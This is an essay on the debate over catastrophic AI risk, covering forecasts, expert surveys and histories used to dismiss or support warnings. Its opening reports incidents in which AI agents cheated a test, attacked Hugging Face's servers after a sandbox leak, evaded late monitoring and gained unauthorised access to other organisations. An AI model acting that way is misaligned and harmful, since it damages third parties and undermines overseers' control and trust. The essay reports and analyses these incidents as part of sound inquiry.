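Many of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader would also check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so continuing the attack gained them nothing. Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that win by the rules in ways nobody wants, but these agents were also mistaken about what the rules were.

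The account partly supports both Hinton and LeCun. LeCun is right that the sandbox leaked and that the agents were trying to pass a test people had set them. But OpenAI says no human directed the dangerous actions, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked. Hinton's claim that the agents collaborated is well supported, but his claim that they conspired to deceive the researchers is less well supported, since most of what OpenAI describes is cheating on a test.

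Some people on Bluesky called the episode a marketing stunt, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The dates are evidence against this, because a company staging a stunt would probably have made itself look more competent. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI admitted its part five days later, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 19, more than a week after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

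Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by October 16 OpenAI had published 19 examples of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These four are weaker evidence that agents can escape, because a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the real internet while their instructions described a simulation without internet access.

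Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A wider search of roughly 481 million found no others as serious, which suggests that such incidents were rare, although in many of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack anything. The rate was much higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

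The models in the July tests at OpenAI, Anthropic's four cases and the British test ran with some of their usual safeguards reduced or switched off. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what agents can do than of how often everyday products do it.

### Forecasts that failed

People have been predicting superhuman machines for decades. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes a 1965 prediction by I. J. Good, who originated the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records a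 more recent failed prediction, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

These are forecasts of what machines would be able to do. Anyone who said AI would have destroyed humanity by now was wrong too, but many warnings come without a date, or with only a probability. Critics sometimes supply the date themselves. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". A few lines later, the article describes this as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. If that doesn't happen, somebody could count it as a failed prediction even though nobody made it.

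Predictions that progress would soon slow down have also done badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

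The largest error came from AI researchers. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

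"Almost everyone" is a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year were mostly close. For example, forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their one large error was underestimating progress by 20 percentage points on a test of cybersecurity, the ability that made the July attack possible.

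Fast progress does not show that catastrophe is coming. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress in which AI wipes out humanity in one of the endings. The scenario has been fairly accurate about speed, but that ending remains untested. Speed still matters to the argument because faster progress leaves people less time to make the systems safe.

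### Why catastrophe is still an open question

The best outside assessments so far come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

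Jurkovic and colleagues could work only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. In November METR published a second review, this time with extensive access to private data, of the risk from AI that automates AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

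Someone who wants to dismiss the danger could quote the word "low" from these reviews, and someone who wants to sound the alarm could quote the part about the threshold. But reassurance that depends on a model's limits stops holding as models improve, so a reader can accept everything METR wrote about July 2026 and still think there is a 10% chance of disaster by 2036.

It will also be hard to tell from experience whether such a person is right. Suppose we think it equally likely that the true chance of catastrophe over the next ten years is 10% or 0.1%. If ten years then pass safely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the higher figure was correct as:

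(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 47%

Suppose we start by giving equal probability to two views, one that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade near zero and one that puts it at 90%. A decade without catastrophe would cut the probability of the second view from 50% to about 9%. Survival is therefore strong evidence against people who were nearly certain of doom, but it is very weak evidence against people who said that doom was unlikely and still worth worrying about.

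### What experts believe about catastrophe

In September 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The same month, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Both are prominent experts, but they volunteered their opinions, so we can't infer from them what a typical researcher thinks.

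Shendruk objects that such percentages have no data behind them. This is a fair complaint about their precision, because there are no past cases of civilisations building advanced AI from which to calculate a survival rate. But it applies equally to anyone who puts the chance at almost zero.

More systematic studies often measure something other than the probability of catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could want this while thinking extinction very unlikely. The public's motives can also be mixed. In a poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64% of Americans chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow", but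 a truck driver told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and the big AI companies in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. With so few interviews, this difference between the two groups is more interesting than the number who named the risk.

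The best-known figures on extinction come from 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors surveyed 2,778 people who had published in major AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might lean towards alarm. The survey's lead author replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method had made the results seem less credible than they were.

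About 15% of the people contacted for the survey answered. By the lower figure, 38% of those who answered put the chance at 10% or more. Among everyone contacted, the share would be about 6% if none of the others would have put the chance that high, and about 91% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't determine from the survey alone where the true share lies between them.

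Grace and colleagues also got a higher estimate when they worded the question more narrowly. The median answer was 5% for AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, but 10% for the same outcome happening because people could not control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Different respondents answered the two questions, but a gap in this direction suggests that many of them had no settled number in mind.

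An older comparison gives much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated the risks to humanity for months. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters have the better record on geopolitics, but by Todd's scoring they then underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Their low figure for extinction may have the same cause. But they may still be good at recognizing when a risk of disaster is exaggerated, even if they are bad at predicting benchmark scores.

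In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, and had two people check the results for thirty speakers. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by different speakers. On existential risk, the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships.

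The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what today's AI can do. They differ on how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative AI as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Podcast guests are not a random sample, but their disagreement resembles the one between Wiener and Samuel, who also drew opposite conclusions from the same program.

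### How this compares with climate science

Surveys find that about 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet. No survey shows similar agreement about catastrophe from AI. In 2023, researchers were divided over whether the chance was at least 10%, with large shares on each side. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the closest equivalent to the IPCC's assessments, and it describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

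The comparison is slightly unfair to AI researchers, though. The 97% figure is about the cause of warming that thermometers have already recorded, so it is closer to the agreement that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe is more like the question of how much damage climate change will do by 2100, which climate scientists agree on much less.

A writer who follows weight-of-evidence reporting would therefore report the range of expert opinion about catastrophe, along with who was asked and when. She would be equally wrong about the experts whether she called catastrophe a fringe idea or said that they expect it.

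### Who has cognitive authority on AI?

Scott, Richards and Martin concluded in 1990 that an even-handed study of a live dispute usually helps the side with less cognitive authority. Which side that is in the dispute over AI risk has changed over the past twenty years.

Around 2005, the people warning about AI had very little authority. They were mostly a few philosophers and futurists, such as Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford that year. Most machine-learning researchers ignored them, governments had scarcely considered the subject, and humanities scholars had little reason to take them more seriously than computer scientists did. This is a judgement about reputations, because the best-known surveys of AI researchers began only in 2016. But if it is right, an even-handed history written around 2005 would have helped the people warning about AI with almost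 any audience, simply by treating their reasons as seriously as everyone else's.

By 2023 the people warning about AI risk had gained powerful allies. That May, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war, and its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Britain held an international summit on AI safety the same year. Governments were listening to the warnings, so an even-handed history would probably have been more useful to those who doubted them. Machine-learning researchers were so divided that it is unclear which side such a history would have helped among them.

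The humanities were divided differently. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observed in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that philosophers and other academics had written at length about the danger, while critics of this concern mostly made their case in the media. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, for example, told a newspaper that the focus on extinction distracts from more important problems. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that developed such objections rigorously.

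This suggests the doubters had less authority in philosophy journals. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the humanities, because scholars also leave a claim unanswered when they think it doesn't deserve an answer. Among people who study technology and society, critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru probably had more standing than Bostrom. An even-handed history would then have helped the doubters among some philosophers, and helped those who warned of AI risk among many scholars of technology and society.

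In 2026 the warnings have a great deal of authority inside the AI companies. In July, 1,171 employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that there is a "real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It asks the US government to support developing tools to slow AI research if necessary, a more cautious request than asking for a slowdown now. The balance of opinion may be different in universities, where Field and colleagues found more scepticism.

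Governments are harder to classify because power is easy to confuse with authority. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. This shows what his government wants to do, but he could believe the warnings and still want to beat China. The British government tests models for dangerous behaviour and publishes its findings, so people who warn about AI evidently have some standing there.

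The table shows whom an even-handed history of the catastrophe debate would help if the 1990 finding holds.

| Audience | Around 2005 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | People who warn | Unclear | Doubters at the AI companies; unclear in universities |
| Governments | People who warn | Doubters | Depends on the country |
| Humanities scholars | People who warn | Doubters in philosophy; probably people who warn elsewhere | Unclear |

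Several of these entries are guesses, and someone who measured authority differently would fill in the table differently. The people who warn about AI have plenty of authority if it comes from working on the most advanced models, but the sceptical academics do better if it comes from independence from the companies. Prizes don't settle the question either, since Hinton and Bengio shared their Turing Award with LeCun. A reader could instead trust whoever has the best forecasting record, but she would have to decide whether superforecasters' success in geopolitics matters more than their failure on AI.

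The medical profession and opponents of fluoride agreed about which side had official science behind it, even if they disagreed about whether that side deserved the backing. In the AI debate, each side can name famous scientists and accuse the other of having been wrong before. To apply the 1990 finding, the historian would first have to decide who the real experts are, which is part of what the two sides are arguing about.

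The finding is easier to apply to narrower claims. Hardly any experts think the Hugging Face attack was a stunt, so a history that explained that belief and the accepted account with equal care would probably please people who call it a stunt. A similar history of the belief that AI is certain to kill everyone by 2030 would probably please people who hold it, since even most worried researchers give much lower odds. The same book could therefore help those who dismiss AI risk in one chapter and those who sound the alarm in another.

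## How has history been used to dismiss AI warnings?

Some writers list earlier fears about technology that came to nothing. Others trace the fear of AI to an ideology, a religion or somebody's finances. We can learn something about the people who are afraid from both kinds of history. But most of these histories are one-sided because they don't also explain why other people are calm, and readers can easily take them to prove more about AI than they do.

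### A century of failed apocalypses

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium by Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, refutes the common claim that every new technology, from trains to electric light, once looked like the end of the world. Landau-Taylor found no popular fear during the Industrial Revolution that technology would destroy civilisation, and none when trains and electric light entered daily life after about 1860. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took little notice. The fear that technology would destroy civilisation became popular only after the First World War, when people reasoned that weapons would keep getting more destructive.

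Since then one fear has followed another: bombing, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI. According to Landau-Taylor, the popular fears go through much the same stages.

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Their reasoning is usually sound, given its assumptions, and the public ignores it.
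2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of how it could happen within a decade or two. The arguments get looser, though careful writers state their assumptions and call the picture a scenario.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and drop the caveats.
4. Many people believe it. Some give money to activists, and others stop saving for retirement or decide not to have children.
5. After 20 or 30 years without an apocalypse most people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

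One of his examples of the careful writing in stage 2 is a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which assumed a "relatively unrealistic path" to powerful AI because it was easier to analyse. *AI 2027*, another example, now has a note explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year and that its writers' median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2032.

Landau-Taylor says near the start and again at the end that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the trend, but he hardly does this for AI. He argues that the warnings leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", and that without the graphs and models there is only a group of experts who "just kind of feel a vibe". He also writes that the technology of 2026 doesn't seem especially close to destroying civilisation, but he doesn't discuss what the AI systems of 2026 could do. Three months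 later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By his own advice, we should consider evidence of this sort, though the attack doesn't show that the end is near. Readers who have just read about seven failed predictions of apocalypse will probably expect the AI prediction to fail too, despite his disclaimer.

He treats nuclear winter better. He says activist scientists invented the models in order to frighten world leaders, which is a debunking explanation, but he adds some evidence about smoke. The smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 dispersed faster than the models implied. These observations bear on the theory in a way that the scientists' motives don't. (They don't all count against it, since the Canadian smoke did reach the stratosphere.)

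The essay only partly examines calm in the way it examines fear. Landau-Taylor attributes fear to the shock of two world wars, the skill of activists and an audience that wants stories of doom. He says people stop being afraid mostly because they get tired of waiting. That has little to do with evidence, and he could have asked whether it explains some of today's calm about AI. He also doesn't ask why people like LeCun were never afraid. Tobacco companies knew that reassurance has an audience too, and they paid for it.

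### Technopanics

Other writers call such episodes "technopanics". *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) defines a technopanic as an intense reaction to a new technology by the public, politicians and academics. Intense enthusiasm would also fit that definition, but the people the paper lists as notable examples of extreme rhetoric are all afraid of AI.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say the signs of a technopanic include quasi-religious language about godlike machines, references to films like *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping regulation and a failure to mention trade-offs. These signs describe a style, which people can adopt for good reasons. A physicist who warned about hydrogen bombs in 1950 might well have talked about the end of the world and demanded international control. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues do say that calling something a technopanic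 doesn't make the technology harmless, but that caveat, like Landau-Taylor's advice to judge each prediction separately, is the part people are least likely to quote.

They then ask what people who sound the alarm have to gain. They argue that some campaigners treat panic as a business and want all available resources spent on preventing extinction, and that some companies use the panic as marketing, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. They also look at who funds the warnings. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave $665.8 million worth of another cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism, was the main funder of the Center for AI Safety in 2022.

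These are reasonable things to want to know, but they don't explain everyone who has warned about AI. Wiener had no AI product to sell in 1960, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers. A symmetric account would also cover who benefits from reassurance, and how much. Thierer works at the R Street Institute and Barkley at the Abundance Institute, both of which favour light regulation of technology, so a history that discusses Buterin should also discuss their donors.

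### What a list of false alarms can prove

People who argue from past false alarms group AI warnings with earlier warnings that didn't come true, and infer that the AI warnings won't either. The strength of this argument depends on why the earlier warnings didn't come true.

| Warning | What happened | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley Baldwin, 1932: the next war will wipe out European civilisation, above all from the air. | The war came, and European civilisation survived it. | Baldwin was wrong. |
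| Paul Ehrlich, 1968: overpopulation will cause mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s. | The collapse didn't come, and food is far more abundant today. | Ehrlich was wrong. |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972: growing industrial pollution could make the world uninhabitable. | Most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s. | Not much, because people acted. |
| Carl Sagan and others, 1980s: a large nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. | There has been no nuclear war. | Nothing yet. |

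Baldwin's warning can properly be called a false alarm, because he said what the next war would do and that war took place. Even he was partly right, since bombers did burn London, Dresden and Tokyo, but he underestimated how much damage it would take to destroy a civilisation.

Pollution shouldn't be on the list in the same way. Landau-Taylor says the "normal operation of industry" solved the problem, but he also reports that most wealthy countries required the improvements by law. A factory owner who installs a filter because the law requires it is acting on somebody's warning. Cleaner air is therefore not evidence against the people who complained about dirty air, since their complaints helped bring it about. The same goes for the ozone layer, which manufacturers stopped damaging when they replaced the chemicals responsible.

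People who raise alarms can abuse this reply by taking credit for every disaster that doesn't happen. Programmers spent years repairing computers that couldn't handle dates after 1999, and the public laughed at the fuss when little went wrong. But countries that had prepared much less also had few serious problems, so some of the repairs were probably unnecessary. Anyone who says a warning prevented a disaster should name what people did about it and show that this was enough to prevent the disaster. Ehrlich would struggle to do this, because the plant breeders who did so much to raise harvests had started well before his book came out.

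Nuclear winter is a theory about what would happen after a large nuclear war, so the absence of such a war doesn't refute it. Many AI warnings are conditional in the same way. They concern machines far more capable than today's, built by people who haven't learned to control them, and no amount of good experience with weaker machines can fully test these warnings.

The choice of which warnings to include also matters. Landau-Taylor chose fears that were both popular and apocalyptic, which makes sense for a history of apocalyptic fears. Warnings about asbestos and cigarettes don't qualify, because nobody said that either would end civilisation. But a reader deciding how far to trust scientists when they say a product is dangerous would want those warnings included, and the record of the people who gave warnings would then look much better.

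Lists of extinction warnings have a peculiarity of their own. Every entry has to be a failure, since nobody would be around to add the one that came true. Suppose there had been ten such warnings, independent of one another, and each had a 5% chance of coming true. The probability that all ten would fail is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

So ten failed warnings in a row would be unsurprising even if every one of them had deserved serious attention. If the chance of disaster had been only 0.1% each time, the probability of ten failures would be about 99%, so the record favours the lower figure by less than two to one. Some philosophers think it shouldn't count even that much, because anyone who can read the list must be living in a world where all ten warnings failed. Others think survival is still ordinary evidence. The first argument doesn't excuse failed predictions of famine or flooded cities, because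 those disasters would have left plenty of survivors to record them.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Few people who cite past false alarms check whether the alarms were false. Hansen and Tickner checked 88 alleged false alarms for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that critics of regulation had described as overreactions. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the activity did not pose that risk. They judged this from international scientific reviews where they could find them, then national reviews, then journal articles.

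| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

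The critics had called both global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer false alarms. Lists of false alarms can evidently include real dangers, which is a good reason to check any such list before drawing a lesson from it.

However, four out of 88 makes false alarms look rarer than they are. The MMR scare, among the best-known false alarms of recent decades, lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but it isn't counted here because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 undecided cases turned out to be false, the total would rise to 47, more than half. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their count also can't support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments ignored, because they started from a list of alleged false alarms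 and had no matching list of alleged oversights.

An alarm can be reasonable even when it proves false. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain of swine flu that resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

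Until then, every new strain of flu had led to a major epidemic, so Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong on the evidence of the time. The fear of an epidemic was warranted but turned out to be false, like Wiener's view in 1952 that computers were too limited to be dangerous. Officials did make mistakes, such as giving little attention to a suggestion to stockpile the vaccine and wait, and pressing on after British researchers injected six volunteers with the virus and saw only minor symptoms in four. A historian could criticise them for those mistakes without calling the original fear a panic.

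### Ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres have written the best-known history that traces ideas about AI to an ideology. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their argument. They argue that so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, because of a group of overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of several of these movements hope people will use technology to outgrow their biology, and longtermists give great moral weight to future generations. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' values to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and argue that much of the racism and contempt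 for disabled people in eugenics survives in them.

Gebru and Torres link people who warn about AI to eugenics, which can be very useful to someone who wants to dismiss the warnings. But they don't say that AI is safe. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but can't properly test something as undefined as AGI. That is a reason to worry about AGI, and they think people should question whether to build it at all.

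Torres's history in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* is also closer to Bloor's rule than most of the others. It gives AI's "boosters" and "doomers" common origins, so the same movements help to explain both those who expect paradise and those who expect extinction. But it leaves out everyone in neither camp, such as critics who consider talk of extinction a distraction from the harm AI does now, even though they have political commitments and funders too.

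Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series of articles on eugenics in the twenty-first century, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. This may help explain why they looked for eugenics in AI, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to find it. Likewise, the origins of a warning don't show that the warning is wrong.

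A more direct objection is that the TESCREAL label is too broad. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* points out that Torres criticises people in these movements for repugnant thought experiments, such as whether to torture one person to spare a vast number of others a speck of dust in the eye. Moral philosophers routinely discuss such cases, so an interest in them is poor evidence of a special ideology. Wiener also feared learning machines decades before effective altruism existed, so people can evidently arrive at this fear without the TESCREAL movements, though the movements may explain how it spread and who paid to spread it.

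### Prophecy

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) compares the fear of AI to millenarian religion, in which believers expect a catastrophe followed by a perfect age. The religious story begins with a corrupt world and a prophecy, followed by a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and finally utopia. In the AI version, the prophecy is that AI will free us from our mortal bodies, the threat is a misaligned superintelligence, and the rescuer is the researcher who works out how to control it. Thelot concludes from the resemblance that policymakers can give the warnings less weight, and that the warnings are interesting mainly for the ancient anxieties they reveal.

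This doesn't follow, as one of Thelot's examples shows. To illustrate a rescue without a god, Thelot mentions scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. An astronomer who had found a real asteroid on course for Earth would have to tell a similar story, and a government that ignored her because her warning resembled the Book of Revelation would be making a serious mistake.

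The AI version also combines beliefs that different people hold. The promise of escaping the body comes from optimists like the inventor Ray Kurzweil, while many people who expect extinction don't think anything good will come after it. Landau-Taylor also considered millenarian movements but found them a poor match, because their members were waiting for Christ to bring a utopia, not for machines to destroy the world.

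Thelot applies the religious pattern to hopes as well as fears, and is scathing about who would get into the technological heaven, but the remark about policy concerns only the warnings. If governments should ignore a forecast because it looks like a religion, they would also have to ignore the companies that promise an age of abundance.

### A review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the academic case for existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases and got 233 results. After they removed duplicates and off-topic papers, 81 remained, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

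Many of the papers treated AI as humanity's competitor and measured its progress by games and benchmark tests. Many also linked the loss of control to machine consciousness or something like it, often without explaining how a machine would become conscious. Calculated probabilities were common, and Bareis and colleagues complain that such numbers make guesses look objective. Some of the numbers were reassuring. By their account, one paper suggested that AI built on language models could reduce the chance of a catastrophe to about 0.05%. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, investment and politics on which AI depends.

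Some of this criticism is justified. Writers who make the danger depend on consciousness defend a harder claim than they need to, since OpenAI's agents did not have to be conscious to break into Hugging Face. But the review mostly uses "many" or "some" instead of giving counts, so readers can't easily tell whether a fault appeared in 20 papers or 60.

Bareis and colleagues also go too far when they conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible possibilities that policymakers must prioritise. They have shown that many papers argue badly for the danger, but the danger could still be real.

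The review's method couldn't have produced a symmetric account. The search used phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so it collected papers about danger and nothing to compare them with. Papers that assume people will stay in control may neglect chips and politics just as badly. The review ends with a checklist for readers that includes a question about whether a writer has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI development, but none about an interest in playing down the danger.

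This neglect of the other side leads Bareis and colleagues to at least one odd claim, that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. The claim is odd because Andreessen is one of the most prominent opponents of the warnings. Bareis and colleagues do acknowledge that critics of existential risk seem to publish outside the two databases, which agrees with Swoboda and colleagues' finding that such critics mostly make their case in the media.

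### The case for these histories

A record of failed predictions is evidence about the people who made them. Ehrlich predicted famines that didn't come and later, by Landau-Taylor's account, became a chief organiser of the campaign about nuclear winter. A reader in the 1980s who knew his famine prediction had failed had good reason to check his new claims carefully. Likewise, anyone who wrongly predicted that AI would kill us by a certain date deserves less trust the next time. But Ehrlich's record isn't evidence about Hinton, who didn't predict the famines. It would also be unfair to count only the failed predictions of those who raise alarms, because the people who said that AI progress was about to stall have a poor record too.

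The list of past apocalypses is also useful evidence about public opinion. Millions of people believed that a nuclear war would make the whole Earth radioactive, although fallout spreads too unevenly for that. So the number of people who fear something is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Someone who worries about AI mainly because everybody else seems worried should probably worry less after reading Landau-Taylor, but the list isn't evidence against worries based on what OpenAI's agents did.

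Money and ideology also affect which dangers get attention. Bareis and colleagues report that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's words about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. They say the Center also helped draft a Californian bill on AI safety, which the governor vetoed. Politicians have limited time, so giving more of it to one danger leaves less for others. Bareis and colleagues, who want governments to do more about the harm AI causes now, complain that extinction crowds out other risks. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues make the same complaint, though they fear that governments will regulate AI too much.

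A historian has good reason to study the donors, and she can show, without knowing how likely extinction is, that they made it a prominent subject. It is harder to establish whether they made it too prominent, since some of them may have given money because the evidence persuaded them. She would have to compare the attention each danger received with the evidence for it. She would also have to account for what AI companies and their investors spent on persuading politicians that there was little to fear.

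## How has history been used to strengthen AI warnings?

People who warn about AI often point out that famous writers feared machines long ago, or compare people who aren't worried to climate change deniers. But the age of a fear is very weak evidence that it is justified, and the climate comparison is fair to only some AI sceptics.

### A fear older than computers

Histories of the fear of AI often begin with Samuel Butler, an English writer who was farming sheep in New Zealand in 1863 when he sent a newspaper a letter called *Darwin among the Machines*. Butler treated the lever as an early form of "mechanical life", predicted that machines would replace us as the dominant species, and recommended war to the death against them. The Marginalian (2022), a literary website, calls the letter "a calm, lucid admonition", which understates its call to destroy every machine. Butler is also an awkward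 choice of prophet, because two years later he argued in the same newspaper that machines were extra limbs that made people more powerful.

The narrator of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879) has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs coins and rejects the light ones. He imagines machines that feed, repair and reproduce themselves until natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field". His friend Trost replies that machines are "the slaves of our race" and would stop if we did. Gross (2025) posted the chapter as *AI Doomerism in 1879* on LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss AI risk, and was surprised by how well it anticipated modern fears. An earlier post there, *Shadows Of The Coming Race (1879)*, also praised the chapter's "prescience".

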